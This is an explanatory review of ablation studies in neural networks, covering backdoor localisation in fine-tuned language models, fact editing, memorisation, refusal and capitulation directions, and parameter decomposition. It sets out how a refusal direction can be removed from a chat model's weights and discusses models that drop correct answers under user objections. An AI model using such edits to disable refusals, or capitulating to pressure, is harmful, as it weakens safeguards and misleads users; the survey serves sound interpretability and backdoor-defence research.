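Lin et al. and Masiak et al. disabled different things. Setting a TopKLoRA latent to zero removes part of the fine-tuning and leaves the original model unchanged. Forcing a head to spread its attention evenly also removes whatever the head could do before the poisoning. If the payload disappears after that, the backdoor may depend on an ordinary ability of the head that fine-tuning never changed, such as finding the start of the prompt. Resetting only the head's fine-tuned weights to their base values would show whether the poisoned training changed the head in a way the backdoor depends on.

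## What has ablation shown about facts, memorised examples and refusal?

Someone has to plant a backdoor, but models learn facts, memorise particular training examples and learn to refuse requests during ordinary training. Developers often want to change or remove one of these without damaging the rest of the model. Ablation has located some of them fairly precisely, but their locations have been a poor guide to which parts of the model to edit or retrain.

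### Tracing a fact through a model

Much of the work on facts uses causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022). It damages the model's input and checks which activations repair the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
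3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_intact − p_noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. This calculation has the same form as the recovery score in the rescue test on audio models. A large effect shows that the restored activations carry enough information to bring the answer back. Earlier layers may have put that information there, so the effect doesn't show which weights store the fact.

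Meng and colleagues found that the average effect was largest in early to middle MLP layers. They used this result to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP matrix.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to replace each one with a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by

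rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing were a good guide, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

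That comparison exaggerates the failure of tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, where it was much lower, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

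These experiments used short factual prompts and models that are small by current standards. But there are general reasons to expect localisation and editing to point to different parameters.

### Why the best place to edit can be elsewhere

Suppose that when a model is asked where the Space Needle is, layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer affects the answer. Disabling layer 5 removes the answer, and disabling layer 9 has no effect. An edit then makes layer 9 add 6 to the score for "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle. The model now answers "Paris", although layer 5 still adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". The edit works because layer 9 can override the fact, so its success doesn't show that layer 9 stored the fact.

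Similarly, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers of GPT-J could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layers after it. ROME mainly changes activations at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", but the model predicts the city at the end of the prompt. Attention has to carry the change between those positions, and no attention layer follows the last MLP layer, which probably explains why ROME does badly when it edits that layer.

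A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about which parameters caused the original behaviour. If someone retrains one layer of a backdoored model and the model stops producing the payload, the new weights may be overriding a backdoor in other layers.

### Circuits that change during training

Some developers use localisation to decide which parts of a model to train. They find the components that matter for a task and fine-tune only those. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using individual weight matrices in attention heads and MLP blocks as the components.

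They first fine-tuned the models without freezing anything and tracked how the circuits changed. To measure the importance of a connection between two components, they replaced the activation it carries with one from another input and recorded the change in the output. The distance between the circuits before and after training is

distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

summed over all connections and then rescaled. The circuits changed even when the model had already answered every training example correctly. They changed more for skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, than for facts. In the units that Chen and colleagues use, the distance for attention matrices was 1.54 to 1.65 for two skills and 1.15 to 1.20 for two sets of facts. For MLP matrices it was 0.74 to 0.84 for the skills and 0.41 to 0.46 for the facts.

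They then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its performance on science questions: training all the components, only the 800 in the arithmetic circuit, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training the circuit worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random set. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with circuits and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random sets.

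Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit goes out of date, so the method freezes components that the trained model would have relied on. As evidence, they fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit from the result, and trained only that circuit's components in a fresh copy, which gave clearly better accuracy. This is not a practical shortcut, because obtaining the circuit requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

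An outdated circuit may be only part of the explanation. Many different sets of 800 matrices may be able to learn arithmetic, just as many layers of GPT-J can store a new fact. If so, the original circuit could offer no advantage even if it accurately described the model before training.

Other researchers have reported large benefits from localisation when making models forget facts. Chen and colleagues attribute these benefits to MLP circuits changing more slowly. They compared forgetting biological knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers, with forgetting how to continue repeated sequences, which depends mainly on attention. They measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on the task, and measured retained accuracy on the science questions.

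| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Repeated sequences | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Repeated sequences | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Repeated sequences | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Training the circuit instead of the random set improved forgetting by 0.020 for biology and 0.003 for repeated sequences. The gain was larger for biology, as predicted, but the difference is small and comes from one task of each type.

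### Memorisation in chosen neurons

Researchers rarely know where a network stores what it has learned, so they can't easily check whether a localisation method has found the right place. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by choosing the storage location themselves.

Researchers trained image classifiers after changing 10% of the training labels to random wrong ones. Nothing in a picture of a cat suggests the label "truck", so a network that gives this label must have memorised the example. They kept some neurons in each layer active throughout training and gave each training image its own small set of the remaining neurons, which were active only when the network trained on that image. After training, they set all of these image-specific neurons to zero.

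| Dataset | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on clean training images | Accuracy on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

General damage to the networks can't explain these results. Each dataset has ten classes, so a network that guessed at random would give an image the wrong label it was trained on about 10% of the time. The actual rates were much lower, which suggests that the networks now classify the images by their content. Most of the clean images they forgot were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original data, so the networks had probably memorised those too.

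Training had also prepared later layers for zeros from these neurons, as dropout does.

Researchers can use networks like these to test localisation methods, because they already know which neurons hold the memorised labels. They can run a method without giving it this information, then count how many of those neurons it finds. Masiak and colleagues used the same idea when they confined a backdoor to chosen parts of an adapter.

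Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a check of this kind on four small language models with 12 layers each. All the layers learned one task with correct labels, but only two chosen layers could learn from a second task in which 15% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then tried four ways of finding those two layers:

- Swapping layers with those of a twin trained on the correct labels.
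- Resetting layers to their values before fine-tuning and retraining them on clean examples only.
- Measuring which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Training probes to distinguish mislabelled examples from clean ones by their activations at each layer.

Swapping and retraining, which change the weights, were almost always right. The gradient measurements and the probes, which leave the weights unchanged, ranked a correct layer first just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that the test favours swapping and retraining, because the experiment confined memorisation to whole layers and these methods replace whole layers.

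A benchmark by Chang and colleagues (2023) uses passages that three language models had memorised word for word. Nobody planted these passages in known weights, so there is no list of correct components to compare against. A natural test is to disable the suspected components and check whether the model stops reciting the passage, with the usual controls for general damage.

### Memorisation without a chosen location

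When Dankers and Titov let all 12 layers learn from the wrong labels, memorisation spread much more widely. In two tasks they examined closely, they had to replace or retrain 7 to 10 layers to reverse it completely. Changing any single layer usually had little effect.

Maini and colleagues found similar redundancy between layers in ordinary image classifiers. They reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the rest and retrained that layer only on clean images. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

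A failure to recover would have been harder to interpret. While one layer of an MNIST model was being retrained, accuracy on mislabelled images rose above 70% and then fell below 10%. The other layers evidently still held much of the information, but training ended with a version of the layer that didn't use it.

Memorisation looked more concentrated at the level of neurons. For each image, Maini and colleagues zeroed the most important convolutional channels until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones, and the channels came from many layers.

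This doesn't necessarily mean about five channels store each wrong label. A mislabelled cat still looks like a cat, so the network's general knowledge raises the score of the correct label. The prediction may be easy to change because the memorised label scores only slightly higher.

### Images that survive pruning

Image generators can also memorise training examples. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by an embedding of the user's prompt. For some prompts, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces a near-perfect copy of a training image whatever noise it starts from.

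Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible for the copying. They searched attention layers through which the prompt influences the image, and measured how many standard deviations each neuron's activation on a memorised prompt was from its usual average. They zeroed the neurons with the most unusual activations, along with some of the most active, until the copying stopped. Then they turned neurons back on one at a time and kept off only those whose return restored the copying.

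For prompts that reproduced a whole image, the final set had a median of four neurons. Disabling these neurons reduced the similarity between the generated and training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while disabling random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 prompts, disabling a single neuron was enough. Disabling up to 750 of the identified neurons had little effect on the quality of other images, so the ablation was fairly specific.

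Four is probably an undercount of the neurons involved in copying. If copying needs two neurons, A and B, turning A back on while B is still off won't restore it, so the procedure discards A and keeps only B. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the selected neurons as triggering copying, which other parts of the model carry out.

Memorisation was also spread across more neurons for prompts that reproduced only part of an image, such as its layout. About a third of these prompts needed 50 or more neurons.

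Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether pruning had erased the images or only stopped the usual prompts from producing them. They adjusted the embedding of each memorised prompt for 50 steps to make the pruned model reproduce the image. They tested pruning with NeMo and with Wanda, a method that prunes individual weights. An image counted as memorised if at least one of ten attempts came close to it.

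| Model and images | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pruned with NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| No pruning, other images | 0% | At most 2% |

The unpruned model copied 98% of the memorised images from their original prompts.

The last row makes it unlikely that the search put the image into the embedding, even though the researchers used the image to guide it. Fifty search steps hardly ever reproduced an image that the model hadn't memorised, and doing so reliably took more than 500. A model that had never been trained on the memorised images would be a closer control.

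Researchers still disagree about whether memorisation is confined to one part of a diffusion model. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) finds highly similar sets of neurons when it uses different groups of memorised prompts to locate them, and concludes that memorisation occupies a compact part of the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that different pruning methods select inconsistent weights for the same image, and that different embeddings can produce the same image through different activations.

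These findings are compatible if ordinary prompts produce a memorised image through the same few neurons, but the rest of the model can also produce it without them. Pruning those neurons would then be like removing a backdoor's usual trigger. To remove the images more reliably, Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that brought the images back and fine-tuned the whole model to resist those embeddings.

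### Removing the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that ablating one direction in the residual stream stopped chat models from refusing requests. The direction is the difference between the average activations on two groups of prompts, scaled to length one.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* uses the same ablation and applies it before, within and after every layer. Removing the direction only once could let later layers write it back.

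An experimenter can make the same change permanent by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the matrix of token embeddings, with

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

and treat any biases in the same way. For any input x, the part of the new output along v is

vᵀW′x = (vᵀ − vᵀvvᵀ)Wx = 0

because vᵀv = 1. Nothing then writes along v, so the stream never contains it. The edit described earlier, W(I − vvᵀ), instead stops a matrix from reading the direction.

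This edit changes weights throughout the model, including many that may have nothing to do with refusal. It shows that refusal depends on the direction, but not which weights determine whether the model refuses. Applying the edit to single matrices, and then to groups, would show which ones supply the refusal signal.

### A direction that failed validation

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* looks for a similar direction for capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. The researchers asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to the answers in several ways, such as "Are you certain about that?" To find the direction, they compared cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with cases where it kept the right one, using the same questions for both.

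Before collecting data, they decided that a direction had to rank switches above holds with an AUC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fitting. It also had to do clearly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. They then ablated the direction in three models, including one where the direction had failed this test. The table shows the change in how often each model switched to a wrong answer, with 95% confidence intervals.

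| Model | AUC | Met the standard? | Change in switching, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The failed direction in the smaller Qwen model had still outperformed the shuffled labels, so its activations were related to capitulation, but ablating it had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that the quality of a direction predicts whether the model uses it.

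The evidence for this is weak. The interval for the failed direction includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the direction's true effect could be as large as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. The result for Llama is more informative because its interval excludes a fall that large. However, Llama produced repetitive text in about 13% of conversations when run with the ablation software, whether or not the direction was removed.

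The researchers treat the failed direction as a negative control, but it comes from a different model. It can't show whether removing some other direction from the 7-billion-parameter model would have reduced switching just as much. A better control would be an unrelated direction fitted in that model, as in Foo and Lee's study.

The directions might also partly represent the wording of the objections. Each question had only one conversation for each type of objection, so every comparison between a switch and a hold also compared two types of objection. Directions fitted within each type were broadly similar, which makes wording less likely to explain the whole result.

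### Concentrated, redundant or separable

Removing one direction is enough to stop refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal is the most concentrated of the three behaviours. A direction usually combines thousands of coordinates, and many layers can write to it, so "one direction" can't be compared directly with "four neurons". A model may depend on a few neurons to reproduce a memorised image from its usual prompt, while the information needed to draw the image is spread across the model.

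The evidence for redundancy is strongest for memorised examples. Pruned models produce memorised images again when the embeddings are changed, and classifiers recover memorised wrong labels after losing a layer. For facts, the editing experiments show that many layers can produce a new answer, but not that many layers already hold the old one. Jointly ablating the layers that carry a fact would test this more directly.

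Memorised examples are also the easiest to separate from other behaviour, at least when training assigns them their own neurons. Refusal may be harder to separate from related behaviour, because the refusal direction in Foo and Lee's audio models was not specific to harmful requests.

Refusal and capitulation offer the clearest comparison because the researchers used the same kind of ablation for both. Removing one direction stopped most refusals in the models Arditi and colleagues studied, but left about three-quarters of the capitulation in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The remaining capitulation may depend on other directions, or the fitted direction may capture only part of the right one.

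## Can ablation itself reveal a model's working parts?

Most of the tests so far disabled units defined by a network's architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Each of these units may have several functions, like the image-classifier filters that helped both a backdoor and the ordinary task, so disabling one may disrupt several functions at once. One function can also be spread over many units. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both problems by learning the units from the network. It splits the weights into pieces so that, on any given input, an experimenter can disable most of them without changing the output.

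Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and look for smaller parts that add up to it. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single vector in parameter space to implement this knowledge. Removing that vector should then change nothing on inputs where the model doesn't use the fact. They want a decomposition to have three properties:

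- Faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original parameters.
- Minimality: the network needs as few pieces as possible on each input.
- Simplicity: each piece involves as little computation as possible.

Nothing guarantees that a large network has parts like this. The method can only search for them and test what it finds.

### How the method works

The later versions split each weight matrix separately. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced most of the following steps.

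1. Write the matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and writes along one output direction, u. The pieces can outnumber W's rows or columns.

2. For each input, use an auxiliary network to predict every piece's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, weakening the piece at all should change the model's output. If g is 0, the experimenter should be able to weaken the piece by any amount or remove it. If g is 0.4, the piece can drop to 40% of its strength but no lower.
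3. Choose a number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and calculate its mask, m = g + (1 − g)r. The mask always lies between g and 1.
4. Multiply each piece by its mask, add the pieces together, and run the model with the resulting matrices.
5. Compare the output with the original model's output on the same input, and adjust the pieces and the auxiliary network to reduce the difference.
6. Penalise high values of g, so that the auxiliary network marks as few pieces as possible as important.

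Without the penalty, the auxiliary network could give every piece an importance of 1. All the masks would then be 1 and the output would be right, but the decomposition would not show which pieces are necessary for a given input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats the remainder as one more piece, whose importance is always 0. The pieces and the remainder therefore add up exactly to W, but training discourages the remainder from affecting the output.

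### A matrix with two pieces

Suppose x₁ is 1 if the input contains a trigger and x₂ is 1 if it asks about a capital city. Otherwise they are 0. Two neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

Each neuron responds to both the trigger and the question, so disabling either one affects both. But the weight matrix is also the sum of two rank-one pieces. Piece A adds x₁ to both neurons, and piece B adds x₂ to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂:

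(h₁, h₂) = x₁(1, 1) + x₂(1, −1)

If only the trigger is present, the neurons' values are (1, 1), and both come entirely from A. B's mask can therefore take any value, so its importance is 0. A's importance should be 1. If the auxiliary network instead predicts 0.5 for A and r is 0.2, A's mask is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The neurons' values are then (0.6, 0.6), and training raises the prediction to reduce the error.

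Splitting the matrix into one piece per neuron would also reproduce W. But both neurons are active when either the trigger or the question appears alone, so the total importance over these two inputs would be 4, compared with 2 for A and B. The penalty therefore favours A and B. An experimenter could then disable A to remove the response to the trigger without changing the response to the question.

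A weight matrix can be split in many ways, just like an ordinary LoRA adapter, and the ablation requirement helps to choose between them.

### Why every combination matters

If one piece adds 3 to the score for some answer and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would therefore count both as unimportant. The masks can also remove only one of the two, which changes the score by 3, so training has to mark both as important.

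A decomposition can even pass a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once when it has nothing to do with how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes one that contains a separate piece for every training input. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own input and has an importance of 0 on all the others. One further piece makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is just a lookup table, but every output is correct when only the important piece for each input is kept. If some of the other pieces stay partly active, they interfere and the outputs go wrong.

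The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work for both.

A piece that can produce a behaviour may not be given high importance. When either of two pieces is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR arrangement), marking just one as important satisfies the requirement, and the penalty favours doing so. An experimenter who removed only the important pieces of a backdoor could therefore leave behind another piece that still triggers the same behaviour.

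### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues' original version, from January 2025, instead used gradients to estimate how much each piece affected the output for a given input. Each piece was a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network. The method kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked pieces and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. This tested only one combination for each input, with all the other pieces removed.

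The researchers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One model computed more functions than it had neurons, so the functions could not each have their own neuron. The method still found a part of the model for each function, with small errors.

By June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues had identified several obstacles to using it on larger models. Storing many pieces, each as large as the network, takes a great deal of memory. The results depended heavily on how many pieces they chose to keep, and nobody would know the right number for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor estimate of an ablation's effect.

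Their stochastic version uses rank-one pieces, a learned prediction of importance, and random values of r. It can't try every combination, but it samples many over a long training run. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones that the original method had struggled with.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic version to transformers. In a toy model that continues repeated sequences, it recovered the two-step circuit they expected. In GPT-2 small, it found pieces related to concepts such as golf and basketball. But they decomposed only part of GPT-2, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that they didn't measure how well the pieces held up under ablations chosen to do the most damage.

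### What random masks miss

Suppose the auxiliary network marks 100 pieces as unimportant, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to a score and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. With random masks, most of the effects still cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that add to the score lowers it by 5, and random masks are extremely unlikely to come close to that combination.

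Adversarial parameter decomposition, the version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searches for such combinations by using gradient ascent to adjust the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. It then trains the pieces and the auxiliary network to reduce the error. It also uses random masks, and it penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, because the researchers had noticed pieces that seemed to serve two unrelated functions.

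One of their examples shows how a weaker test can mislead. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers looked for a small set of pieces that could produce this prediction. When they used the importance values themselves as masks, which removes every unused piece at once, they found a set of only 14 pieces, but it failed completely under adversarial masks.

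They then used adversarial masks to find a larger set of pieces, and disabled those that write the second attention layer's output at the last token. In the original model, this lowers the probability of the bracket to 0.015. With adversarial masks on the unused pieces, the probability fell to 0.021. But with the unused pieces simply removed, it stayed close to 1. Removing them had created a model that could predict the bracket without that layer's output, which the original model needs.

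### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings and split the other 24 matrices, which total about 28 million parameters, into 38,912 pieces. After training, about 10,000 of these were still in use. An average of 205 pieces had an importance above 0 at each token position.

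The table shows the model's loss on new text when it runs on the pieces without the remainder. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
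| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping about 2% of the pieces in use at each position therefore leaves a working language model, but it predicts text no better than the original did early in training. Some of what the original learned must depend on pieces that the decomposition marks as unimportant.

Adversarial masks do more damage. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every next token the same probability. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy the model's predictions.

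The researchers want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every possible search. Unused parts of a network may interfere slightly, and a long search can add up these small effects into a large error. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone would realistically perform, but acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying answer about how much robustness is enough. In a backdoor test, an importance near 0 is therefore a prediction, which the experimenter still has to check by disabling the piece and measuring what happens.

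### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also compared their method with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. They replaced all four MLP layers with either transcoders or masked pieces. With the same number of active units, the masked pieces raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting the units.

That comparison favours parameter decomposition because the researchers trained it to preserve the model's final output, while they trained the transcoders to reproduce the activations at each layer. When they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, but it performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

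Transcoders and parameter decomposition differed more clearly when the researchers varied the number of available units. Transcoders used almost all the extra features, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even as the number available increased eightfold. This stability suggests that the ablation requirement limits how freely the method can create new units.

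A piece can also span several attention heads. Many language models have a head that mainly attends to the previous token. This model has one too, but other heads in the same layer share the behaviour. The researchers found that ablating one such piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the other pieces of the same matrix had very little effect. An experimenter who disabled one head at a time could have missed this shared mechanism.

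### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has one clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers tested this by trying to make the model predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", to produce a surprised face (":o"). The edit had to leave predictions after other colons unchanged.

They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP output matrix that mainly responded to the beginnings of emoticons, and chose one. They kept its input direction v and replaced its output direction u:

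W′ = W − (u + αo/‖o‖)vᵀ

Here o is the direction that raises the score for the letter "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this piece responds to emoticons with a negative value, and the two negatives cancel.

The edit worked, but fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on 947 examples gave a better balance between predicting "o" and leaving other predictions alone. An adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed predictions less on nearby text than the manual edit did, but more on the rest of the data. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so the result may not be typical.

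As with editing facts, success here is weak evidence about the original mechanism. To find out whether the model's usual emoticon predictions depended on the piece, researchers would have to remove it without adding anything.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a later edit that made the same model unable to predict German text by changing only the multiplier on one piece labelled as related to German. Training on about four German tokens was enough to reduce German predictions to chance with little damage to English, whereas LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens. The edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training was designed to preserve only English. The adapters damaged both languages, even when restricted to the matrix containing the German piece.

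The comparison of training data favours the edit, because the decomposition had already used German text. The edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the piece wasn't purely German. The best multiplier was negative, which reversed the piece's effect, so the edit isn't an ablation test either. Setting the multiplier to zero would show whether German predictions depended on the piece.

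### Does it work on larger models?

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. One reason to doubt this is the amount of computation it needs. From the dimensions they give, the auxiliary network that predicts importance has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it was trained to describe.

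Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the adversarial version on larger models and got poor results. They also propose a competing method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from.

To test whether the pieces had recognisable meanings, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. To test editing, they chose a feature from a separately trained sparse autoencoder and removed the pieces that seemed to affect it most. They measured how much this changed the chosen feature compared with other features, then divided the result by the same measure for randomly chosen pieces,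 so a value of 1 means the edit was no better than a random one.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd one out, adversarial version | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Editing, adversarial version | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues think the adversarial version works poorly on deep models partly because it learns from errors in the final output, which have to pass back through every later layer. Adding a local training signal like the one in ASPD raised its odd-one-out scores only to 43%, 25% and 24%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

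These results raise serious concerns about scale, but they don't settle the question. Cao and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well. Their main comparison used one matrix from each model, whereas the original experiment decomposed all the matrices together. The editing test measured changes in the models' internal features, not in their output text.

Cao and colleagues left out of ASPD the training objectives that test combinations of ablations, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. ASPD's pieces may therefore be easier to interpret without meeting the strict requirement that unused pieces can be removed in any combination. Both properties matter to an experimenter who wants to disable a backdoor.

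A reader of the announcement raised another concern, that the method favours pieces that matter on few tokens, when the most important mechanisms in a model might be active on many. The method did find one piece, for attending to recent tokens, that was important on 96.7% of tokens, which partly answers the concern. But the penalties still count against such pieces, and we can't tell from one example how many the method misses.

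### Has anyone tried it on a backdoor?

No published study appears to have tested any of the three versions, or ASPD, on a planted backdoor. The closest work uses other methods to separate backdoors.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) looks for a single direction in image models' weights that controls only the backdoor. It estimates this direction from the difference between two sets of weights and subtracts it from the backdoored model. The paper reports that this removes the backdoor while preserving what the model learned about clean images. But the method targets the backdoor from the start, rather than splitting the whole model into parts and then finding that one of them is the backdoor.

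*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates the effects of the trigger and the poisoned weights by running a clean and a poisoned language model, each with and without the trigger. Let M be the score for the attacker's answer minus the score for the original one. The part of the backdoor that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

M(poisoned, trigger) − M(poisoned, no trigger) − M(clean, trigger) + M(clean, no trigger)

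The paper then traces these effects to features from sparse autoencoders, so it divides the model's activations and not its parameters.

Parameter decomposition would have difficulty isolating an unknown backdoor. If the text used to train the decomposition never contains the trigger, the backdoor's weights don't affect the outputs that the decomposition is trained to preserve. The pieces and the remainder must still add up to the model's original weights, but nothing in the training favours putting the backdoor's weights in a piece of their own. They could be spread over many pieces or end up in the remainder.

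An experimenter who knows the trigger could include triggered examples in that text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also suggests decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which would leave much less to search. Masiak and colleagues trained models in which a backdoor was confined to chosen parts of an adapter. These models would suit a first trial, because the experimenter could check whether the pieces important on triggered prompts came from those parts.
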